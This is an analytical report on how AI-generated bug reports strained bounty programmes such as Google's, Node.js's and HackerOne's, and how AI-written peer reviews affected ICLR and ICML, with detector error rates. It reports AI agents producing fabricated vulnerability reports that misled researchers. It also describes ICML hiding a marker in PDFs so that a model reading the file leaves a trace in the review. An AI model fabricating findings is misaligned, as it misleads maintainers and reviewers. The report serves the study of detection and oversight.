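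Node.js, widely used software for running JavaScript on servers, began requiring a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0 early in 2026. The project had received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* gives the usual number as six or seven a month. NodeSource, which sells tools for Node.js, blames automated tools and generative AI for the increase. The project complained only of low-quality reports, which it said had been increasing for years.

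At first, newcomers without a score could still submit a limited number of reports. On February 19 Node.js withdrew that exception. Newcomers must now either send a Slack message to the people in charge of its security releases or first earn a score on other projects.

HackerOne's own arrangement is gentler. People get three trial reports to share among all the programmes whose thresholds they miss. One confirmed finding restores the allowance to three, but after three failures they must wait 90 days, so someone who keeps guessing wrong can send only about twelve reports a year. Someone who is right half the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in three attempts, compared with 3% for someone whose guesses are right 1% of the time. This is close to Spence's costly signal, because the limit hardly restricts careful people but quickly stops careless ones.

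These odds assume one account per person. With a hundred accounts, the same guesser has three hundred attempts. A reputation score is also a poor guide to someone who has recently changed how they work. Ross McKerchar, security chief at the software company Sophos, told the *Financial Times* that AI agents sometimes misled experienced researchers as well as amateurs, according to *Computing*. The sender of the fabricated overflow report that curl received in December 2023 had a decent reputation on HackerOne.

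### Identity checks and people who want the verdict

Both platforms responded to the multiple accounts by checking identities. Bugcrowd first required proof of identity only from accounts with ten or more invalid reports, and suspended some for 30 days after ten consecutive invalid reports. In May it extended the check to everyone submitting to its managed bounty programmes. It also limited how many reports a poorly performing account can have under review at once, and began requiring a CAPTCHA before every submission. HackerOne made identity checks compulsory for bounty programmes between July and September.

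Neither platform requires identity checks for unpaid programmes, so a newcomer can build up a record there. Researchers who cannot or will not prove who they are can no longer earn bounties. The checks have not reduced the total number of reports. HackerOne introduced its checks during its busiest quarter, when volume rose 22% from the previous quarter. Lee writes that the ratio of good reports to bad is improving, but does not say by how much.

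One group of submitters at Bugcrowd may not have wanted the bounty. The company traced a number of offending accounts to security firms that appeared to be training AI systems on its verdicts. The firms sent thin reports from several fake accounts, and each "valid" or "invalid" from a Bugcrowd analyst showed whether the AI system's guess was right. This gave them free expert judgement that would be expensive to buy. Cutting rewards would not deter such a firm, but a deposit might if it cost more than hiring an expert to check the guess. Identity checks might also deter them by making fake accounts harder to open. Bugcrowd based this account on its own investigation and did not name the firms.

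### Google's demand for proof

Google launched its reward programme for open-source software in August 2022. It pays for reports of flaws in code the company publishes, such as the Go programming language and Angular, a toolkit for web applications. Rewards run from $100 to $31,337 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

In March 2026 Google complained of a massive surge in AI-generated reports. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding errors, such as buffer overflows, in code that no attacker could reach or where the error hardly mattered. CSO Online (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the quoted announcement Google asks for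 "higher-quality proof" regardless of how the reporter found the flaw.

The new rule covered reports of memory corruption in the two most important of the programme's four tiers of projects. According to Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, reporters had to provide either a fix that the project's maintainers had already accepted or a reproduction using an existing test program in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source projects.

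Checking a reproduction takes very little effort, because a machine can run it. Requiring that the test program already exist also matters, because people who write their own can call a function in a way that no real application would and then report the crash, much as AI tools did with odd sequences of curl's options. However, OSS-Fuzz does not exercise every part of every project, so some real flaws need the other kind of proof, an accepted fix. The maintainers then do the judging before the bounty team sees anything, which moves work from the bounty team to the maintainers.

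GitHub has had similar trouble with its own bounty programme and describes a sharp increase in submissions that lack a proof of concept or depend on theoretical attacks that fail under scrutiny.

Google tightened the rules again in April. It stopped offering rewards or credit for flaws in the two lower tiers, and cut the top reward for supply-chain reports in one of them to $3,133.70. Supply-chain flaws lie in how software is built and delivered, such as a leaked password for the account that publishes it. From October 1 Google refused new reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the software itself) in every tier. It blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts supply-chain reports and has promised an update on the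 paused part in the first quarter of 2027.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that demanding proof failed. Google asked for these proofs only for memory corruption in the top tiers, and had no equivalent for flaws such as a faulty filter that lets malicious code into a web page. It also has not published how many reports arrived before and after March.

Researchers can still earn money through Google's Patch Rewards Program, which pays between $100 and $15,000 for a security improvement once it has stayed in a project for a month without being reverted. Reviewers still have to read bad patches, but the programme pays nothing for a finding submitted without a fix.

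Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty without trying other measures first. According to Computing, it did so in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports" and hoped to return with better filters.

### Lower prices for what AI finds easily

Google kept its Chrome bug bounty open but changed the rewards. According to Google, Chrome had received more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*). The base reward for a memory-safety flaw is now $500, with more for flaws that attackers can readily reach and exploit. Researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also asked for shorter reports, containing little more than a reproducer, because AI had made long write-ups easy to produce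 and Google's own tools could explain a bug.

Google has raised its rewards for the hardest attacks on Android. An attack on the security chip in Pixel phones that needs no action from the user and survives a restart now earns up to $1.5 million, compared with $1 million before. Google says it is favouring the kinds of flaw that are harder for AI tools to find. For flaws in most parts of the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, it now wants proof that somebody can exploit them on an actual device.

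The price cuts would make sense even if every report were accurate. By Laszka and colleagues' formula, a programme that spends $100 on each report and pays $500 for a flaw worth $2,000 to the firm breaks even at a validity rate of 6.7%. If Google's own AI would probably have found the flaw a few weeks later, and the outside report is therefore worth only $700, the validity rate has to exceed 50%. Google's AI tools find many flaws. Its Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, and changed its bounty to favour findings that its own tools would miss.

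This hurts people who made a living from reporting ordinary Chrome bugs and benefits specialists in difficult attacks. Google expects its total payments in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

### Why the Internet Bug Bounty paused

The Internet Bug Bounty, the HackerOne-run fund that once paid curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions on March 27, 2026. Software companies finance it, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

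Slop posed little risk to the fund, which paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and made public. The project's volunteers had therefore dealt with all the bad reports before anyone asked for money. HackerOne (2026) attributed the pause instead to AI-assisted research, which it said had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder, whose work AI had made much easier, and 20% to the project, whose volunteers had to fix the flaw.

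Rice's figures show the same imbalance among HackerOne's customers, who fixed only 19% more flaws than a year earlier. If they had been fixing valid flaws as fast as they arrived in March 2025, about 6,700 a month, they would now be fixing about 7,900 a month and receiving 11,700, so the backlog would be growing by 3,800 a month. Customers fix critical flaws faster, in a median of under 15 days. Keverenge quotes a similar warning about Google from the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, who say that flaws found with AI inside and outside the company have left it "completely overwhelmed" and are affecting how it handles Android fixes.

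The pause stopped payments at Node.js, which had taken part since 2016 and has no budget of its own for rewards. The project still accepts reports through HackerOne and answers them as before, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

### AI triage and its unpublished error rates

HackerOne's agents now process nearly half of all reports, closing those that are clearly spam, duplicates, informative or not applicable. The company introduced automatic closing in stages, starting each stage only after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline. Lee writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple cases. If the reporter comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it, and the customer can reopen any report.

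Lee gives no accuracy figures, and an average would be of little use to researchers, who need to know how often the agents close reports of real flaws. At March's volume, the agents would handle about 23,500 reports a month. If 1% of those described real flaws and were wrongly closed, about 235 would go unnoticed each month unless somebody objected. Experienced researchers will probably object, but newcomers may assume the agents were right.

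Google has automated triage of Chrome bug reports, which used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes each. The system removes duplicates, reproduces the bug, rates its severity and sends it to the right team. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month. Reproducing the bug is a more reliable test than judging the report's text, because it checks whether the bug actually appears. But the published estimate doesn't include how many real flaws the system missed.

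At Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, people still make the final decision on each report. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, argues that a general-purpose model can summarise a report but cannot reliably judge it until someone teaches it the product's design, its known false alarms and the rules for evidence. This favours large vendors, because a platform serving many customers has to learn each product separately and a volunteer project has to find time to write the instructions.

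None of these systems is designed to reject reports for being written by AI. Bugcrowd argues against doing so, saying that detection produces too many false positives and that some of the best research now uses AI.

### Why Google reports mostly invalid submissions and curl mostly accurate ones

Google closed its programme because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, in the same month that Stenberg was urging people not to ignore AI-assisted reports to curl. Part of the disagreement is about the word "valid". The available figures count different things:

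| Programme | What the figure counts | Share of reports | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne customers, about 2015 | valid reports | 19% | varied |
| Sophos, since December 2017 | flaws that earned a payment | 19% | yes |
| HackerOne customers, March 2026 | flaws confirmed as exploitable | 25% | varied |
| curl, April 2026 | confirmed vulnerabilities | 15 to 16% | no |
| curl, 2026 | vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs | nearly 60% | no |

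HackerOne's figure for 2015 comes from its *Introducing Reputation*. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions. If only vulnerabilities count as valid, about 84% of curl's reports are invalid, which Stenberg could fairly have called the vast majority. By that measure, they are no better than the reports that paid programmes receive. They look mostly accurate because curl also counts ordinary bugs, which its maintainers want to fix.

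Google's programme is stricter. It requires a flaw that substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of users' data, as Markovic quotes the rules, so an overflow in code that nobody can reach does not qualify. At curl the same overflow would be "just a bug" and would probably earn the reporter some thanks. Google's March complaint covered errors of this sort as well as invented ones, but the company has not said how many of each. "The vast majority" could mean 84% or 99%. Google would have to read about six reports to find a valid one at 84%, and a hundred at 99%.

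The choice of target probably matters too. An AI agent can build, run and attack curl, a single program, in an afternoon. Google's programme covers the software in all its public GitHub repositories, including minor projects, and a scanner that works through them will find plenty of suspicious but harmless code. Google warns that scanners relying only on AI agents often have high rates of false positives.

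Duplicate reports further lower the share counted as valid. Lee says that programmes covering open-source code get more duplicates because many people run AI scanners on the same repositories. If five people each report the same three real flaws, all fifteen reports are accurate, but a programme that credits only the first reporter of each flaw counts three as valid, or 20%. curl also gets duplicates. Google scans its own code heavily too, so an outsider using similar tools is more likely to report something the company already knows. Google has published no count of duplicates, so how much of the gap this explains is a guess.

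The evidence that payment lowers the quality of reports is weaker than the timing at curl suggests. HackerOne's validity rate held steady while many of its customers kept paying, though an average across so many programmes could hide some that did as badly as curl in 2025. Wordfence and Chrome were still paying after AI-assisted reports became common. Google stopped paying for flaws in its lower tiers in April and still closed those tiers to reports in October. This suggests that ending payment did not solve the problem there, though most of the trouble may have been in the tiers that still paid.

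Node.js comes closest to a clean test of how payment affects reports. It stopped paying in the spring but kept its reporting form in the same place, so comparing its reports from before and after could help separate the effect of money from that of better tools. But it had already barred newcomers in February, which alone would have reduced the slop.

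## ICLR 2026: AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

Bug bounty programmes can cut their rewards, and curl stopped paying altogether, but an academic conference can't do this because its reward is publication. Conferences also recruit many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers, so the same people can use AI to write their papers and, a few weeks later, their reviews.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest machine learning conferences. It runs on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read submissions and their reviews during judging. Outsiders can therefore scan both with AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text.

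### How ICLR judges a paper

Authors submit papers without their names on them. Three or four reviewers read each paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and rate it on a fixed scale. At ICLR 2025, a 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold, a 6 just above it, and an 8 a clear accept. The authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their ratings before the area chair recommends a decision. ICLR publishes the authors' names at the end, even on rejected papers.

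ICLR 2026, whose reviews came out in November 2025, received 19,525 valid submissions, according to ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026). The organisers desk-rejected 779 and authors withdrew 5,042. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4% of valid submissions and 39% of those that reached a decision.

The 76,139 reviews came from 18,054 people, an average of 4.2 each. A year earlier, ICLR had 11,603 submissions and 18,325 listed reviewers, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). Submissions grew by 68% while the number of reviewers stayed about the same, though the earlier list may include people who never wrote a review.

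*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes that a review takes three hours. At that rate, the ICLR 2026 reviews took about 228,000 hours, or 43 hours per accepted paper. Withdrawals save little of this time because authors tend to withdraw after seeing low ratings. In 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the papers in the lowest-rated tenth and almost none in the highest-rated tenth.

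### Pangram's scan of papers and reviews

Soon after the reviews became public, authors began posting suspicious ones. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary from that month, collects several. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the reviewer's AI could not read the figures. Another pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its preamble.

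Machine-learning researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse the whole conference. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, took up the offer and published its results on November 18, 2025. According to the Nature article *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, the company scanned about 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram tested the papers and reviews. Pangram extracted each paper's text with software that reads page images, because ordinary converters mangled the line numbers and tables. It then removed the formatting, since language models' typical formatting could trigger the detector by itself. The detector divided each paper into segments and reported the share that looked AI-written. For reviews, Pangram used a newer model called EditLens,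 which grades each text as fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated.

EditLens classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors apparently relied on AI much less. About 61% of papers were mostly human-written, 9% were more than half AI text, and about 1% were entirely AI-generated. The last figure is slightly low because ICLR had removed some generated papers before Pangram downloaded the rest.

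Fully generated text was thus about twenty times as common among reviews as among papers. The two figures come from different detectors, but a gap in that direction makes sense. Authors put their names on papers that can advance their careers, whereas reviewers are anonymous and unpaid, and a careless review mostly harms the authors. If each of the 15,899 fully generated reviews took a few minutes instead of three hours, ICLR received about 48,000 fewer hours of expert reading, or 24 working years.

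### What the error rates imply for 76,000 reviews

Pangram tested EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. EditLens wrongly graded about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. At these rates, even if no ICLR 2026 reviewer had used AI, it would still have graded about 76 reviews as lightly edited, 15 as moderately edited and 8 as heavily edited.

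The 2022 conference had about 10,000 reviews (Gusev, 2026, *Twice-Told Critiques*). With no errors in 10,000 reviews, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 23 of the 76,000 reviews in 2026. That is under 0.2% of the 15,899 that EditLens flagged, so nearly all of those reviewers must have used AI in some way.

The control doesn't measure how often EditLens mistakes polished reviews for generated ones, because nobody was polishing reviews with AI in 2022. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI to improve their wording, but letting AI write the whole review could break its code of ethics. Gusev tested whether two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, make this distinction by having an AI model polish the language of 2,100 old human reviews while keeping every point. MELD flagged 39.5% of the polished reviews and GigaCheck 7.7%, compared with about 0.1% of untouched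 human reviews for each.

Those rates matter because many reviewers edit their reviews with AI. In a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, EditLens classed 32% of the reviews as AI-edited, which would be about 24,000 reviews across the conference. MELD would flag about 9,600 of these and GigaCheck about 1,900. MELD flagged 44.6% of all ICLR 2026 reviews and GigaCheck 16.5%, so about 28% of MELD's flags and 15% of GigaCheck's would fall on reviewers who had followed the rules. More than a quarter of a detector's flags can therefore be wrong even if it misclassifies only one human-written review in a thousand.

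The sample comes from Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, who compared EditLens with their own detector, which takes into account what a review criticises:

| Grade | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human-written, refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows for certain which of these reviews AI wrote or helped write, and Duarte and colleagues do not claim that their detector is the more accurate one. Both detectors found AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, so that finding is fairly secure. The number that AI wrote outright is much less certain, since Sem-Detect's rate would put it at about 3,800 instead of 15,899.

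Pangram has a commercial interest in the higher number, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. The 2022 control makes it unlikely that the company exaggerated the use of AI in general, but it doesn't test where EditLens draws the line between heavy editing and generation. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on 58 reviews that authors had publicly claimed were AI-generated. Pangram rated 86% as fully AI-generated and 3% as fully human-written. Its ratings mostly matched the authors' suspicions, though the authors and the detector could both mistake a heavily polished review for a generated one.

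Gusev's scans of other years show how quickly the practice spread:

| ICLR edition | Reviews flagged by MELD | Reviews flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |

The detectors agreed closely until 2025 and then diverged. More polishing could explain this, because it would raise MELD's figure faster than GigaCheck's. GigaCheck may also be missing text from some models, since it detected only 66% of test reviews written by five language models, while MELD detected all of them.

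### Detector flags as advice to area chairs

ICLR's rules for 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI and made them responsible for the result. Pangram published its scan too late for ICLR to change these rules, but ICLR explained that month how it would enforce them. It would use detectors to find suspicious papers and reviews, and would act only when an area chair or a more senior official found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. It also said that reviewers who wrote very poor reviews could have their own submissions desk rejected.

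The organisers ran two detectors on every review. If both classed a review as entirely AI-generated, they emailed the area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality. They already warned area chairs about very short reviews in much the same way. They did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the writing but whose judgements were sound.

Requiring two detectors to agree lowers the number of false accusations but lets more generated reviews through. Of 415,248 reviews written since 2023 for conferences and journals, Gusev found that MELD and GigaCheck both flagged 12.2%, only MELD flagged 24.9% and only GigaCheck flagged 2.1%. Requiring both to agree would therefore drop about two thirds of MELD's flags. ICLR did not name its detectors, so its rates may differ. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested popular detectors on more than 50,000 reviews and concluded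 that none could reliably separate permitted polishing from forbidden generation (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*). They also warn that if people know about the false positives, guilty reviewers can blame the detector.

ICLR has not published how many reviews it flagged or what area chairs did about them. It said it would remove reviewers from the pool if area chairs had repeatedly flagged them for low-quality work, which is a mild penalty for someone who did not want to review in the first place. The threat to reject a reviewer's own paper is stronger, and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, carried out such a threat in 2026.

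### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. ICLR's organisers found such citations in many submissions, using software that extracted the references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. Unlike AI-written prose, a fake citation is something a person can identify with certainty.

The software still produced many false positives. For example, it flagged real papers when authors cited them by English translations of their foreign-language titles. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the conference, then checked all of them again. At least three people examined a flagged paper before ICLR desk rejected it, and authors could appeal.

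This was necessary because even a low error rate would affect many honest papers. If each submission has 50 references and the software wrongly flags one real reference in a thousand, an honest paper has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. The software would then wrongly flag about 950 of the 19,525 submissions, more than the 779 that ICLR desk rejected for all reasons. ICLR has not said how many of the 779 had invented references, only that such references partly explain why the number was unusually high.

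Checking references is like running a reproducer for a software bug, because a machine does most of the work and the result does not depend on the author's style. But it catches only careless authors, since others can run a similar checker before submitting and delete the invented references without changing anything else in the paper.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with problems such as blank placeholders or notes saying that the reported results were not real. One paper describes the values in five of its tables as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors should replace with real ones. Shah found the papers with an automated search and then checked them by hand. The notes do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive, and some authors may have uploaded a draft. But a reviewer who relied on those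 five tables would have been judging placeholder numbers.

### The identity leak

On the morning of November 27, 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but an hour after that, ICLR heard that a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was circulating. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

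The bug had existed since the start of the rebuttal period, so the organisers could not tell which score changes were honest. They froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and assigned a new area chair to each paper. The new area chairs had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. ICLR later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years.

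The reset makes ICLR 2026 look harsher than it was when its public scores are compared with other years' final scores, because scores usually rise during the discussion. In 2025, reviewers of papers that went on to a decision raised 30% of their ratings and lowered 1.5%, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. Pangram's scan came nine days before the leak, so comparisons between AI-written and human-written reviews within its data are unaffected. The effect of the detector flags on decisions is much harder to determine, because ICLR replaced the area chairs in the middle of the process.

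### Scores, length and repeated criticisms

Pangram found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Emi argues that if reviewers were only using AI to rephrase their own opinions, the average scores would be the same, so many must have let AI judge the papers too. This holds only if reviewers who use AI would otherwise score papers like those who don't. Busy or unsure reviewers may use AI more often and may also give higher scores even without it.

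Other evidence on scores is mixed. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo et al., 2025) reported that AI-assisted reviews raised scores and acceptance rates. Some informal analyses of ICLR reviews found that AI-written ones were harsher, and authors have complained about both lenient and harsh AI reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial at ICML 2026 in which allowing reviewers limited help from AI had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

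Baumann and colleagues measured how well human and AI reviews predicted ICLR 2026's decisions. They found 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, more than half of all papers that reached a decision. If one picks an accepted and a rejected paper at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The difference remained among papers with at least two reviews of each kind.

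Area chairs may have caused some of that difference by discounting reviews they knew or suspected were AI-written, and the decisions are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the AI scores clearly carried less weight, and an author who received two AI reviews out of four had fewer than four useful opinions.

AI reviews also tend to repeat each other. Gusev had a language model list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027.

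Among ICLR 2026 and 2027 papers with both flagged and unflagged reviews, pairs of reviews that the MELD detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs. To test whether similar wording alone could create this gap, Gusev had AI rewrite pairs of old human reviews from outlines of their points, which raised overlap by only 0.9 points. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so flagged reviews don't explain the whole increase. Some of the unflagged reviewers may have used AI to find problems and then written the review themselves.

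An additional review is less useful when it repeats criticisms from the others. At ICLR 2026, a third review added an average of 6.12 criticisms that the other two had not made, compared with 5.46 a year later. Ghosh and colleagues, whom Gusev cites, found that language models take more than half of the weaknesses they list from a paper's appendix. In their sample of ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses taken from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027.

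### What good writing still tells a reviewer

Good prose used to take effort and knowledge of the field, so it was reasonable for a busy reviewer to be more suspicious of a clumsy paper. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues found that polish has become a misleading sign of quality in manuscripts written with AI help. They also found that researchers produced more papers after they started using language models, so editors now see this misleading polish more often.

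Pangram found that ICLR 2026 papers with more AI-generated text got lower scores on average, despite their fluency. The cause is uncertain. Authors with weak results may rely on AI more, or reviewers may recognise the style and mark it down.

ICLR reviewers also score a paper's presentation and contribution separately. Bichler and Gopal found that from 2024 to 2026, papers with better presentation scores were more likely to be accepted even when their other scores were equal, though presentation had about a third of the weight of contribution. They do not claim that polish caused acceptance, and a clear argument has value whoever wrote it, but the presentation score now partly reflects how well an author used an AI system.

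In September 2026, ICLR offered authors a week of free feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which checks experiments, technical correctness and English (ICLR, 2026). Only the authors see the feedback. When Google ran the same scheme at ICML, 31% of the responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments, so the tool can improve the research as well as the prose. However, authors who use it get less from an AI-written review, because they have already seen the criticisms an AI system would make.

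### Growth and quotas at ICLR 2027

In October, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) posted a screenshot showing 55,972 submissions to ICLR 2027, more than in all earlier editions combined. By November 6, public ratings had appeared for 40,458 papers, 115% more than a year earlier. Another 1,682 had been desk rejected and 492 withdrawn, which leaves about 13,300 of the 55,972 unaccounted for. Many of these were probably abstracts that were never followed by a full paper, since ICLR collects abstracts first.

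AI is an obvious explanation for the jump, though Arbuzov and colleagues say they cannot test it with their ratings data. Submissions were already growing fast, but at the 2023 to 2025 pace, ICLR 2027 would have had about 26,400 reviewed papers, roughly 14,000 fewer than it did.

The organisers had prepared for growth by limiting submissions. Each author could appear on at most 20 papers, including at most one with no author qualified to review. ICLR said it would desk reject excess papers at random if authors did not withdraw enough, which gave authors a reason to choose their best work first.

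The limits are fairly loose. By ICLR's count, fewer than 0.2% of authors were on more than 20 papers the year before. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several papers. The second limit would therefore have affected at most 8% of submissions, and each of those authors could still have submitted one.

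ICLR had good reason to look at these papers, since it desk rejected a quarter of them and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee. A quarter would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in its retrospective, so the two figures must count different things. But some of the papers were excellent, and the rule mostly burdens newcomers. Authors can also evade it by adding a qualified reviewer as an author who did none of the work, and ICLR asked people to report offers of this kind of authorship.

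Arbuzov and colleagues estimate what the growth did to the quality of decisions. In their model, each paper has a true quality, and each review measures it with a random error. They infer the size of the error from how much reviewers of the same paper disagree compared with how much papers differ from one another. Then they simulate a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the best average scores:

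| ICLR edition | Reviewed papers | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Chance that a top-tenth paper is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% |

"Quality" here means whatever independent reviewers would agree on, so the model does not measure whether their judgments would be right. It also treats all reviews of a paper as independent, which Gusev's results make doubtful for 2027. If AI reviews share the same mistakes, reviewers will look more reliable than they are.

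The decline up to 2025 came from papers becoming harder to tell apart, as clear accepts (ratings of 8) dropped from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings. Either outstanding papers became a smaller share of submissions or reviewers became more reluctant to praise them. Reviewers did not disagree more, since the variation between reviews of the same paper fell slightly.

The share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell by 5.4 points in 2027, and 4.7 of those points came from how the conference coped with the load. The average paper had 3.1 reviews instead of about four, and the rating scale had four levels instead of six, which left 21% of the simulated papers tied at the cutoff. Restoring the number of reviews to the 2026 level would take another 50 working years, on top of 188, and raise the share of papers that belong from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

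*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes a different process. Software would first check each paper's form and basic soundness. Authors would then rank short summaries of other people's papers, with twenty authors reading each one, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. In the researchers' simulation, this takes a little over half the expert time needed to give every paper three full reviews, and it finds more of the best work. The gain depends on authors judging papers from summaries about as well as reviewers judge them from the full text, which is a big assumption when AI can write an attractive summary of any paper.

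NeurIPS grew more slowly but faces the same pressure. It had 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025), and 30,709 submissions in 2026. One of its smaller tracks, for position papers, had a stricter rule than ICLR, requiring authors to write substantially all of the text themselves and allowing AI only for copy-editing and similar changes (NeurIPS, 2026). Enforcing that rule requires distinguishing AI-polished text from AI-generated text, and the detectors disagree most on that distinction.

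## ICML 2026 and AAAI-26: one conference restricts AI reviews, another supplies them

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI and then looked for abuse, but two other large conferences took different approaches. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers opt into a ban on AI and rejected the papers of those who then broke it. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence produced an AI review for every paper.

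### Two sets of rules at ICML

ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. Before setting the rules for 2026, the organisers surveyed past reviewers, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). Only 74 of 500 people answered the survey that offered a complete ban as an option, but their answers suggested a divided community. About 40% strongly preferred to review without AI, and about 30% strongly preferred to use it. About half wanted nobody to use AI to review their own papers.

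ICML therefore wrote two policies. Policy A prohibited language models entirely. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, look up related work and polish their own text. ICML's published rules barred Policy B reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions to put to the authors, or even a summary.

Authors could insist on Policy A if they were willing to review under it themselves, and they did so for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and 50% accepted either. Nobody who preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, but about nine in ten of those who accepted either did. Overall, 63% of the 17,886 reviewers worked under Policy A's ban.

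### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML did not use AI-text detectors to enforce the ban. The program chairs put a hidden marker in each PDF, which usually left a recognisable trace in the review if a reviewer gave the file to a language model and copied its answer. A person then checked every flagged review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported the results in March 2026:

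| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews that broke the ban | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers removed because more than half of their reviews broke the ban | 51 |
| Papers desk rejected | 497, about 2% of submissions |

The chairs put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A detector that misjudged one honest review in a thousand would have wrongly flagged about 53 of them. The trace shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point, and the chairs stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

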